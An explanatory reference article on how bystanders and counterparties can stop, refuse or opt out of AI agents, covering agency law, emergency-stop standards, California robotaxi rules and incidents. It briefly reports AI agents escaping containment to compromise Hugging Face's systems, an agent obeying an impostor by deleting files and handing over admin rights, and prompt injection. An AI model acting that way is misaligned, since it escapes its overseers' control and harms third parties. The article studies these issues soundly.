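# How people who did not commission an AI agent can stop it, refuse it or opt out

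## Non-principals and what it takes to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. It may book a flight, answer a company's telephone, collect pages from websites or drive a taxi. The people who build, run or use an agent direct it through accounts and passwords they hold. Its actions also affect people without that access, such as a pedestrian in front of the taxi, the owner of a website or someone who answers its call. Their ability to stop an agent, refuse it or opt out in advance depends on a scattered set of safety rules, web conventions, consumer laws and court orders.

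*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), an article on how law allocates the power to halt machines, describes an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat. The only person present is a child, who has no account and does not understand the system. The oven has no mechanical stop like an escalator's. Stopping it requires permissions the child doesn't have, and whoever has them is somewhere else. The stop fails even though the agent is not resisting anyone and its owner would presumably welcome the interruption. The scenario is one of six that Perez drew from the literature and documented incidents, and it is not evidence that such fires happen often.

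### Principals, bystanders and counterparties

The vocabulary for these people comes from the law of agency. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) takes the definition of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard American summary of the common law. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead defines agency as one person's capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. The law therefore deals with three parties, the principal, the agent and the third party. Riedl and Desai (2025) complain in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer science has mostly modelled two, the program and the person who programs or uses it.

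Here, a principal is any person or company whose instructions an agent follows by design: its developer, operator or user. This definition is broader than the legal one. An agent's principals may want different things. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that pays $450 for an item sold elsewhere for $425 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. Although the user has a grievance, she is still a principal.

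Everyone else the agent affects or deals with is a non-principal, or outsider. A bystander is an outsider who is merely present or feels the effects, like the child in the kitchen. A counterparty is an outsider the agent deals with, such as a shop, a website or the person it telephones. A customer who chats with an airline's bot is also a counterparty, because the airline set the bot its task even though she types the questions.

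Agency law mostly protects third parties' bargains. Desai and Riedl (2026) set out the rules in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. If an agent has authority and discloses the principal, the contract binds the principal. If the third party does not know who the principal is, or that there is one, the law also makes the agent a party to the contract, so that the third party has someone to enforce it against. Human agents therefore have a reason to say whom they act for. Bystanders, who have no contract, get less protection. For them, agency law determines when a principal is liable for an agent's wrongs, a question that usually arises after the damage is done. None of these rules gives third parties control over the agent, because that control belongs to the principal by definition.

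The comparison with human agents fails in several places. Software does not consent to serve anyone, as Desai and Riedl note, and it does not fear a lawsuit, so a rule that punishes the agent for hiding its principal has little force. Kolt doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions nobody can interpret. Outsiders also lose a way to stop the agent. If a stranger shouts at a human courier who is reversing towards a pram, the courier will brake, whatever the employer's timetable, because he can hear the warning, has a conscience and could lose his driving licence. Agency law never had to provide for this, but a software agent will respond to a stranger only if somebody builds in that ability.

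Desai and Riedl also think that a requirement to tell third parties who the principal is could be quite robust in software, whereas among humans it depends on good behaviour and the fear of liability. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents in use, suggests that developers have seldom built such protections. It found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts in its corpus, but rarely found notice to those people, an identifier an outsider could use to refer to the action, or a way to challenge it.

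### Halting, refusing and opting out

Halting an agent means stopping an action already under way. Refusing it means declining to deal with it, or keeping it out of one's own property or system. Opting out means refusing in advance, through a standing notice or a registration. Someone who hangs up on an automated caller refuses it, and if she then adds her number to a do-not-call list, she opts out. Neither step halts the campaign's calls to other people.

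A counterparty can stop an agent's transaction by refusing to take part. Desai and Riedl describe a user who tells an agent to buy two pints of blueberries from a particular store for no more than $4 a pint. The agent cannot do this without the store's cooperation, because the store's software interface determines which requests go through. Desai and Riedl treat this as a large part of the answer to fears about rogue agents in commerce.

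The argument holds only where the seller knows it is dealing with an agent. OpenAI's agent Operator, released in January 2025, types, clicks and scrolls in a browser much as a human user does, according to Kolt, so a shop may mistake it for an ordinary customer and see no reason to refuse it. Middlemen have also bypassed sellers before. Desai and Riedl themselves cite an allegation that the delivery company Grubhub listed restaurants without their permission, which led to delayed orders and complaints. Refusal also helps only people who have something the agent needs, which the pedestrian and the child do not.

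Successfully refusing an agent access to one's own systems does not stop it from running elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As Perez recounts, the company's defenders detected and ended the break-in without knowing who was behind it. Four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the intruders were its own agents. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems, but it could not shut down programs that ran on someone else's machines for an operator it could not identify.

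Halting is hard even for people with far more access than that. Perez counts at least six sites at which someone might interrupt a running agent, typically under the control of different firms:

- the model, which generates the next instruction;
- the interfaces that connect the agent's program to its tools and to outside services;
- the server hosting that program;
- the servers hosting the model, which often belong to another firm;
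- the chips inside those machines;
- the electricity that feeds them.

If the provider stops the model, instructions the model has already issued may still be carried out. If a service cuts off access, the program may retry, pick another tool or take another route. If the deployer shuts down the program's server, someone can start the program again elsewhere. Stopping the agent at any of the six sites doesn't recall messages it has sent or reverse payments it has made. A website owner can block the agent only at their own website, while other people control the rest of the agent's system and the other websites it may visit next.

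### Four dimensions and five conditions

Perez's main claim is that a stop is an institutional arrangement and the button is only one part of it. He analyses such arrangements along four dimensions. Technical affordances are what someone can physically or digitally interrupt, where, how quickly, and with what collateral harm. Interruption authority concerns who may stop what, under which conditions and against whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence or signals sufficient to justify a stop. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts, whether only an expert's or anybody's.

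An escalator has a stop button, anyone present may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and lay knowledge is enough. With AI agents, these four conditions are divided among different parties. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence warrants a stop, and knowledge of the risk is spread across developer, deployer and user. People outside that group have almost no role. Perez finds that the AI rules he surveyed, unlike older safety regimes, end up "writing the bystander out" as a source of knowledge that the law will act on.

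Perez's four dimensions help someone who is designing a legal regime. The five conditions below cover the same matters from the position of a person facing an AI agent. They are derived from his dimensions but are original to this reference. When all five hold, an outsider has countermand power, meaning the ability to make an agent stop or change course whether or not its principals agree.

1. Notice: she can tell that an AI agent is acting and that there is a way to stop it. Her knowledge cannot count for anything if she lacks it.
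2. A channel: some button, address, phrase or file carries her objection to a point where it can take effect, and she can use it without an account.
3. Authority: her signal binds the agent or its operator, by design or by law, on her own judgement of the situation and without a principal's consent. This condition gathers up Perez's questions about authority, evidence and standing.
4. Effect in time: the action stops before the harm is complete, at enough of the sites to matter. A message can reach the right place and still reach it late, which is why this is separate from having a channel.
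5. No penalty: a good-faith use of the stop does not cost her money, legal exposure or a service to which she was otherwise entitled.

The fifth condition has the loosest connection to Perez. He holds that any regime must settle liability for wrongful stops, and the condition allows fines for pranks. It is meant to protect people who stop or refuse an agent in good faith. For example, a shop with the right to bar shopping agents will be slow to use it if doing so means losing its place in a marketplace.

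The child in the kitchen can see smoke but may not know that software is running the oven, and has neither a channel nor authority. A telephone number printed on the oven door would provide a channel. But if the person who answers must first reach the account holder, authority is still missing, and probably time as well. A clearly marked red switch that cuts power to the heating element would meet all five conditions for this hazard. The agent might keep sending commands to the cold oven, but an outsider sometimes needs only to stop the effect and can leave the program to its principals.

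This is a strict test, and a mechanism that fails it may still be worth having. A notice that most operators honour spares many people a lot of trouble, but it is still a request, and an operator who finds it inconvenient can stop honouring it.

### Why the owner's control does not settle the matter

Much of the technical work on stopping AI concerns whether a system will let the people in charge of it correct it or switch it off. Perez reviews a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards and penalties cannot express an absolute duty to obey a shutdown command, because the penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer must instead rank the stop command above every other objective. Even if engineers managed this perfectly, they would still have to decide whose command the agent should obey. If it obeys only its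 owner, it will stop taking down a neighbour's fence when the owner tells it to, but it will also resume on the owner's command while the neighbour protests. Such a system would be fully correctable, but only its principals would have a say in what it does.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* draws an older, different distinction between genies and sovereigns. As the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* paraphrases it, a genie is an AI that carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Unlike a sovereign, a genie pauses regularly, which gives its master chances to reconsider, but these pauses help a bystander only if the master chooses to listen.

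### The case against an open stop

Letting anyone stop any agent could cause harm. Pressing an escalator's emergency button needlessly can injure riders, but a prankster has to go to the station to do it. If agents could be stopped by message, a prankster could stop thousands at once from home. Rivals would have a stronger motive than pranksters. A retailer could freeze a competitor's ordering agent on the busiest day of the year, and a bidder could freeze the other bidders' agents. The loss would fall on users who had no part in the dispute, and it could be serious where an agent is monitoring a patient's sensor readings or allocating power. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

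In one documented case, an agent obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match that of the agent's owner. Perez reports that the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. Prompt injection exploits a similar weakness by planting text in data that an agent reads, so that the agent follows someone other than its principals. Perez concludes that a system must authenticate every stop command and verify that the sender is entitled to give it.

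Requiring credentials stops the impostor, but it also shuts out the child, who has none. The escalator button avoids this dilemma because only someone standing beside the escalator can press it, so it needs no password. The button also does nothing except stop the escalator, whereas the stranger with the borrowed name gained control of the system. A stop that works only at close range, and that halts without redirecting, is therefore much safer to give to everyone than one that anybody can send from anywhere. Manufacturers can mount such a switch on an oven, a robot or a car, but an agent that works by e-mail has no physical surface to mount it on.

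## Safety standards and statutes: who may press an emergency stop

Anyone may stop an escalator by pressing the red button at either end. Engineers define an emergency stop as a control that a single human action triggers and that overrides a machine's other functions. Technical standards specify how this control must behave. Whether a stranger may use it, or can reach it, varies widely among escalators, trains, robots, driverless cars and software.

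### Escalators

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. According to Perez, who draws on press reports of the surveillance video, riders passed McCluskey on the adjacent staircase for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on, and nobody pressed the marked stop button. An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

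Accounts differ on whether anyone called for help before staff arrived. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, a passer-by called 911 after about 18 minutes, which brought MBTA staff. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), citing records that NBC Boston reviewed, reports that nobody had contacted the emergency services when the employee arrived. The escalator ran for more than twenty minutes beside people who could have stopped it, while the inspector on duty, who had started his shift at 4:45, worked through the checklist for opening the station.

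Four of the five conditions for countermand power seem to have held that morning. The riders had a button within reach, they were entitled to press it, it would have worked at once, and nobody would have punished them. The fifth condition, notice, is doubtful. The two people who pulled at McCluskey evidently wanted to help, and pressing a button is easier than freeing a man from a moving staircase, so perhaps they didn't think of the button. The MBTA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reproduces a statement in which it told the public that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency", and the MBTA also began a campaign to remind riders of the buttons.

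On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time somebody used the stop within about two minutes, according to Perez. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the MBTA identified the rescuer as the person ahead of her on the escalator. The woman injured her hand. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the MBTA publicly praised the rescuer. Passers-by had also pressed the button in June, when an escalator in neighbouring Cambridge caught a rider's loose clothing. Crews freed that rider unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

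The campaign may have made the difference, but three accidents are too few to show that. Newspapers had covered McCluskey's death in May, so some riders would have known about the button anyway. The July rescuer was also standing in front of the victim, whereas the people who passed McCluskey were on another staircase before dawn. Perez points out that McCluskey's case looks unusual compared with camera footage of public conflicts, where researchers found that at least one bystander stepped in nine times out of ten. But a fight is a more familiar emergency than a shirt caught in a machine, and people may be more likely to know what to do.

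Publicising an emergency stop can make misuse more likely. Washington's transit authority at first chose not to publicise its escalator stops because it feared that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. The fear was reasonable, because the emergency stop was abrupt, while the "glide stop" used for ordinary halts slowed the steps gently over about a metre and a half. The authority ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

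London's railway byelaws address this risk with a fine. They forbid anyone to stop an escalator except in an emergency, or to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". This wording allows for honest mistakes, so the fine is compatible with the fifth condition. Catching offenders is harder, because when everybody present can press the button, it may be impossible to work out afterwards who is responsible for a needless stop. Perez cites *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.* (1997), in which Maryland's highest court refused to infer that a store was negligent just because someone had an accident on its escalator.

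### Train alarms

The alarm handle on a train gives passengers less power than the escalator button. British law first required railways to provide a means of communication between passengers and crew in 1868, and the current rule still requires only a way to reach someone who can take appropriate action. Perez explains that on current carriages, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop immediately or continue to the next station.

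Leaving the decision to stop with the driver is sensible, provided that passengers can tell that somebody has received their message. Passengers can leave a burning train far more safely at a platform than in a tunnel, and a train that stops on the line affects every train behind it. The passenger knows there is smoke in the carriage, but the driver and the controllers know where the other trains are.

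People who cannot halt a machine themselves, and who hear nothing from whoever can, may try something more dangerous. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm but could not open the doors, and investigators found that fear spread because passengers perceived "little or no response". About thirteen people, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. A similar failure followed at Clapham Common in 2023, when around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a train that was still partly in the tunnel. The alarm had worked as designed in both cases.

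Railway passengers have also often misused the alarm handle. In 1933 it carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and pulling it without reasonable cause remains an offence. One British operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. This is evidence against a stop that anyone can use, but the number is fairly modest for a handle within reach of every passenger. It also comes from a setting where only people on the train can pull the handle.

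Railways have made stop signals from their own staff binding on drivers. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, guards, gatekeepers and other staff likely to be near an obstruction carried detonators, small explosive charges to clip to the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop, whatever he thought of the reason, and if no further signal followed, he had to assume there was danger. Even a junior employee could therefore stop a train, but this authority came with the job, so a passer-by who saw a fallen tree did not have it.

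### What happens to the machine when someone presses stop

ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. In the passages that Perez quotes, one human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the stop must override every other function. The standard also expects designers to place the control where the operator, and anyone else who may need it, can reach it safely. Releasing the button must not by itself restart the machine. These rules suit machines controlled by an AI agent fairly well, because the stop overrides any commands the agent keeps issuing, and a person has to reset the control before the machine can move again.

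The standard does not define "anyone else". The designer decides who that is in a risk assessment, by considering who is likely to be near the machine and what could happen to them. For an escalator, this includes every member of the public, while for a machine behind a factory fence it includes the people who work there.

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories:

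- category 0 removes the power immediately;
- category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power;
- category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

ISO 13850 allows only category 0 or category 1 for an emergency stop, so the machine must end up without the power to move. The choice depends on what the machine does when it loses power. A circular saw may keep spinning for some time if someone only cuts the current, but its motor can brake it quickly. For a simple conveyor belt, cutting the power may be enough.

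Cutting the power to a chemical plant can cause an accident, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. An abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Plants therefore shut down in a fixed order, with trained operators and automatic systems bringing each part to a safe state. California law accordingly lets any oil refinery employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. American workers who reasonably fear death or serious injury may also refuse the dangerous task, though the plant keeps running.

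A well-meant shutdown can cause harm even when the machine is already standing still, as happened at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013. On the night of 5 July, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied with air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed the railway's instructions, cutting off its fuel and switching off its electrical breakers. As outsiders, they had no way of seeing that the engine was still supplying the brakes. The air pressure leaked away over the next hour or so, and the train rolled into the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

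### Factory robots, delivery robots and humanoids

Emergency-stop standards suit industrial robots well. A typical arm is bolted to the floor, and brakes clamp its joints when it loses power. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for these robots, requires an emergency stop at the stations from which people control them, within reach of the workers who face the hazard. Fences or sensors keep everyone else at a distance, so there is little reason for the standard to provide for strangers.

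Delivery robots travel among people who have no connection to their owners. Most have four or six wheels and will not fall over if they lose power, so an emergency stop button on the lid would be easy to build. Legislators have tended to require other features. Virginia's 2017 statute on delivery robots, one of the earliest in the United States, required brakes capable of a controlled stop and a marker with the owner's name and contact details. The robot's own control system operates the brakes. A pedestrian can call the contact listed on the marker, but the person who answers decides whether the robot stops.

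The button has drawbacks here too. Children would press it for fun, thieves would use it, and a robot that stops halfway over a crossing would block wheelchair users and traffic. A designer could reduce many of these problems by making the button pause the robot briefly instead of shutting it down. The robot would then move out of the way unless someone pressed again. This pause would not count as an emergency stop under ISO 13850, because the machine would keep its power, but it might be more useful to a person who only wants to get past.

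Humanoid robots are harder to stop safely because they need power to constantly adjust their joints and keep their balance. A category 0 stop is hazardous because it cuts the power and the robot falls, quite possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A category 2 stop would let the robot freeze and keep balancing, but ISO 13850 does not allow it for emergencies. That leaves category 1, in which the robot would first crouch, sit or lean on something and then switch off. This takes time and will not work if the balance system has failed, which may well be the reason for the stop.

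To press a button on a humanoid's back, a bystander also has to step within range of its arms. A wireless stop avoids this, but somebody has to carry the transmitter, and the owner will normally give it to a member of staff. ISO has begun drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. Its title confines it to industrial settings, where employers decide who comes near the machine. It would not by itself settle what a visitor, shopper or pedestrian should be able to do about a humanoid in a public place.

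### California's rules for driverless cars

California has gone further than most places in specifying who may interrupt a driverless vehicle. The legal basis is the California Legislature's *AB 1777* (2024), whose duties on manufacturers begin on 1 July 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) supplied the detail in regulations, which it announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some of these took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

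If a driverless taxi has stopped across a street where firefighters are trying to lay a hose, an officer can first telephone the company. AB 1777 requires each manufacturer to keep a dedicated line for emergency response officials, and the DMV's rules require the company to respond to their calls within 30 seconds.

Each vehicle must also carry a two-way voice device that connects officials nearby with a remote human operator, and the DMV sets the same 30-second limit for the response. The telephone line and the voice device only connect an officer to a person who may be able to move the taxi, much as a train alarm passes a passenger's message to the driver.

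If the remote operator cannot help, the officer can use the manual override, which lets a person take over the vehicle by hand. The regulations require manufacturers to give first responders access to it. Manufacturers must also update their plans for dealing with first responders every year and meet new training requirements. The override is the only one of these powers that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation at the time, but it only works if the company has built a working system and the officer knows how to use it.

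To keep more taxis from arriving, an official must send a geofencing directive, a message ordering a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area. The company has two minutes after receiving it to direct its fleet accordingly. Vehicles inside the zone must leave, and no others may enter until the incident ends. The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction to its fleet, and a taxi hemmed in by fire engines will need longer to leave. If the company fails to comply, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit, depending on the circumstances. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

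The rules also cover traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. A police officer who sees one may issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which must state at least the alleged violation, the date, time and place, and the licence plate. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the DMV within 72 hours unless the DMV sets another deadline. The notice does not stop the car, but if notices accumulate, the DMV may use its new powers to limit the size of the company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates.

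All of these powers belong to officials. The telephone line and the voice link are for emergency response officials, the override is for first responders, only emergency officials can issue a geofencing directive, and only peace officers can write a notice. A wheelchair user blocked by the taxi has none of these powers. She can call the emergency services, but they may decide that her problem doesn't warrant sending an officer.

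This restriction is easy to defend for the geofencing directive, because pranksters and rival companies could otherwise send one from anywhere. The case is much weaker for the voice link, because anyone using it has to stand beside the car and a human operator still decides what the car should do. Companies may answer passers-by, but AB 1777 does not require them to. Opening the link to everyone would give bystanders roughly what train passengers have between stations.

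Even officials exercise most of these powers through the owner. The officer asks or orders the company to act, and the company complies because it wants to keep its permit. This is still countermand power as this reference defines it, because the company has a duty to comply whether or not it agrees. But it is slower and less certain than a stop button, and it works only against a company that needs a permit and can be found.

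### Stop duties in AI law

The European Union's AI Act, a statute written for AI in general, addresses stopping in Article 14(4)(e). The provision concerns high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many AI systems used in hiring, essential services and safety equipment. The rules for that category do not apply yet. When they do, providers will have to design these systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state.

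The Act requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build in a way to stop it and to explain this in the instructions. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer screening job applicants, appoints an overseer, and the stop button is for that person. The Act does not give the applicants, or anybody else the system affects, a way to press it. According to Perez, it doesn't give public authorities one either.

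Article 26(5) may give outsiders an indirect way to stop a system. Under it, a deployer must suspend a system if the deployer has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. An outsider's complaint could presumably supply that reason, and a deployer who ignored a well-documented complaint would be taking a legal risk. But the deployer still judges the complaint, and the outsider cannot speed up the decision.

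Authorities have slower powers to restrict a system or take it off the market. If a system breaks the rules, the national authority must require its operator to bring it into line, withdraw it or recall it within fifteen working days at most. If a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the authority can still require measures to remove the danger. The European Commission may order providers of the general-purpose models beneath many AI products to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could take a bad product out of use across a whole country, but they are little help to someone who needs an agent to stop the same day.

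The United States has no comparable federal law. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in Congress in July 2026, but Perez found in October that Congress had not enacted any federal regime for stopping AI, so the bill does not yet give anyone that power. Its title also doesn't specify who would control the switch, which is the main question for outsiders. A bystander could petition a federal agency that controlled it, but she would be no better off than she is now if the developer had to build the switch and keep it for itself.

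The federal government has stopped an AI service without such a statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it finished restoring access on 1 July. The order worked, but only a national government could issue it, and the government relied on export law because no law about halting AI was available.

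Perez also surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, among them statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. He looked for three things: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a requirement to build in the capacity for one. Only seven of the forty contain a binding provision of any of these kinds:

- the EU AI Act;
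- California's AI Transparency Act;
- China's 2023 measures on generative AI;
- China's 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI;
- South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization;
- South Korea's Framework Act on AI;
- Vietnam's Law on AI.

Of the seven, only the EU AI Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for halting a system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a customer's licence to use a product. The Korean provision is stronger than the European one in one respect, because anyone asked to activate the emergency shutdown must comply unless there is good cause not to. But only a government agency can make the request. Several of the remaining 33 instruments, including the risk-management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mention stopping without making it binding. In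 others, developers undertake to delay or withhold a model, which does not stop one that is already running.

The count is low partly because of what Perez chose to include. He left out laws that regulate older activities in which AI is now used, such as vehicle codes, so California's rules for driverless cars are not among the forty. Machine safety rules do not count as AI governance either, although they provide the only stop button in this section that a stranger may press on her own judgement. His three categories also have no place for a stop that an affected member of the public can use. Outsiders may therefore have somewhat more power than the survey suggests, but that power comes from older laws about particular machines.

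Counting legal texts also does not show whether anyone will use a stop that the law requires. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and they have the training and the controls to do it. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. The overseer under Article 14 will often be in a weaker position than a pilot, watching a system that seldom needs intervention and whose decisions seem better than the overseer's own. Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that these policies legitimise the algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

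California's vehicle rules are easy to test. An officer can time whether the company answers within 30 seconds, and the company's records should show when it sent its fleet away. The EU's "safe state" has no similar measure, and it is not obvious what the phrase would mean for an agent that has already sent messages and made payments.

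## Field records: attempts to stop driverless vehicles and robots in public

In January 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi approached the hoses on the ground at a fire in San Francisco. Firefighters tried to stop it but couldn't until they smashed a front window. The city described the incident a few days later in a filing to the state regulator, which was deciding how far to let such services expand.

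San Francisco pieced together its record of these cases from reports by the public, city employees, the press and social media, according to SFMTA, the city's transport agency. Until early 2023 the reports mostly concerned Cruise rather than Waymo, a rival robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The fire department kept its own count, which had reached 55 for the year by August 2023, according to its chief, Jeanine Nicholson. The regulator nevertheless allowed Waymo to run a commercial service with no limits on area, hours or fleet size. SFMTA objected that Waymo did not even have to report how often its cars obstructed the streets.

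Records like these show that attempts to direct a driverless car can fail, but not how often, because a firefighter who successfully waves a robotaxi past has no reason to report it. Austin, Texas, has a public dashboard with 248 reports since 2023, including collisions, stalled cars and failures to follow police directions. According to The Austin Chronicle, city officials told councillors that nobody independently verifies these reports.

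In many of the recorded cases, the car had already stopped and the people around it wanted it to move. A driverless car that cannot interpret a scene will often halt and wait for help, which is reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous when it blocks an ambulance. A stop button like the one on an escalator would not help the paramedics, who need the other half of countermand power, the ability to make a machine change course.

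### The ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others near a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. Roger Patterson, a commander in the local ambulance service, told councillors in April that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after that call and blocked an ambulance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reports that the car was on its way to collect a passenger.

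Bystanders shouted at the car to move while it edged forward and stopped again. A human driver would probably have understood them, but a police officer had to clear the road, and accounts differ on how. Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* reports that he got in and drove the car away. Natario's *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (2026) also says he got in, but reports that he told Waymo's operator the car had to move. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) says he spoke to Waymo through the car's speaker system, and the car then moved into a parking garage.

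The officer moved the car without the company's help only in the first version. Either way, he had to leave other work at a mass shooting to deal with the taxi. Natario said the car blocked the road for more than a minute. The ambulance had turned round and taken another street, and officials said the blockage did not affect patient care.

A second blockage followed within minutes. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos stacked up at the junction of Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances queued behind them. Firefighters and police officers spent several minutes trying to direct the cars south with hand signals. The traffic light went through several cycles in that time, but the cars did not move until the responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

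The responders had the authority to direct traffic and were standing in plain view, so the problem was the cars' ability to interpret their directions. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police said his department had noticed driverless cars struggling with human traffic control since July 2023, and that the cars complied more with traffic signals than with officers. This fits a pattern Perez found in a much larger set of AI incidents. When a way to stop the AI was possible but missing, cases of physical harm mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked the legal or institutional means.

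City staff said Austin also expected the companies to keep their cars outside a geofence, a virtual boundary, of roughly 1,000 feet around a major emergency. Patterson said the one on 1 March was "significantly smaller", and it was also slow to appear. The city could not require this distance by ordinance, because a 2017 Texas law bars local governments from making their own rules for driverless vehicles.

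Firefighters had met the same problem the previous October, when a Waymo entered a fire scene and reversed over a hose. The hose then filled with pressurised water and trapped the car.

### Blackout and fireworks in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across roughly a third of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped in junctions throughout the area. City officials could not reach Waymo that night until the mayor, Daniel Lurie, telephoned personally, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Few outsiders have that option. A Waymo project manager later accepted full responsibility for the gaps in communication.

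From 1 July 2026, California required a dedicated line for officials, which was supposed to make such calls unnecessary. Three days later, more than 100,000 people gathered in San Francisco to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that as the crowd tried to leave, dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026).

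Waymo blamed extreme congestion, and many human drivers also spent hours in traffic. But Waymo's cars made the jam worse. At one junction, a line of Waymos sat behind a disabled one, and drivers farther back slowly realised that they had to overtake the whole line, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026).

The remote staff who had eventually freed the cars in Austin were less able to help here. Many people in the area reported losing mobile phone service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get help. He also estimated that there were a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once. Some of the Waymos ran out of battery and needed towing. Traffic delayed the tow trucks, and some removals took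 three to four hours, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*.

An official could have sent a geofencing directive, but apparently nobody did. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* states that no official issued one that night or in the law's first three weeks, and that the state took no enforcement action in those weeks. The article gives no source for this, and elsewhere it wrongly places the gridlock seventeen days after the law took effect instead of three. CBS News mentions a geofence that night but describes it as part of the advance planning for the event. No report from the major outlets describes an emergency directive, so Live in the Future is probably right, though its article alone is weak evidence.

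Nobody issued such a directive during the fireworks, so the event did not test the two-minute rule for directives, although the same article concludes that the fireworks proved the rule unworkable. A directive at midnight would have come too late, but one sent while traffic was still moving might have kept dozens of cars from joining the jam.

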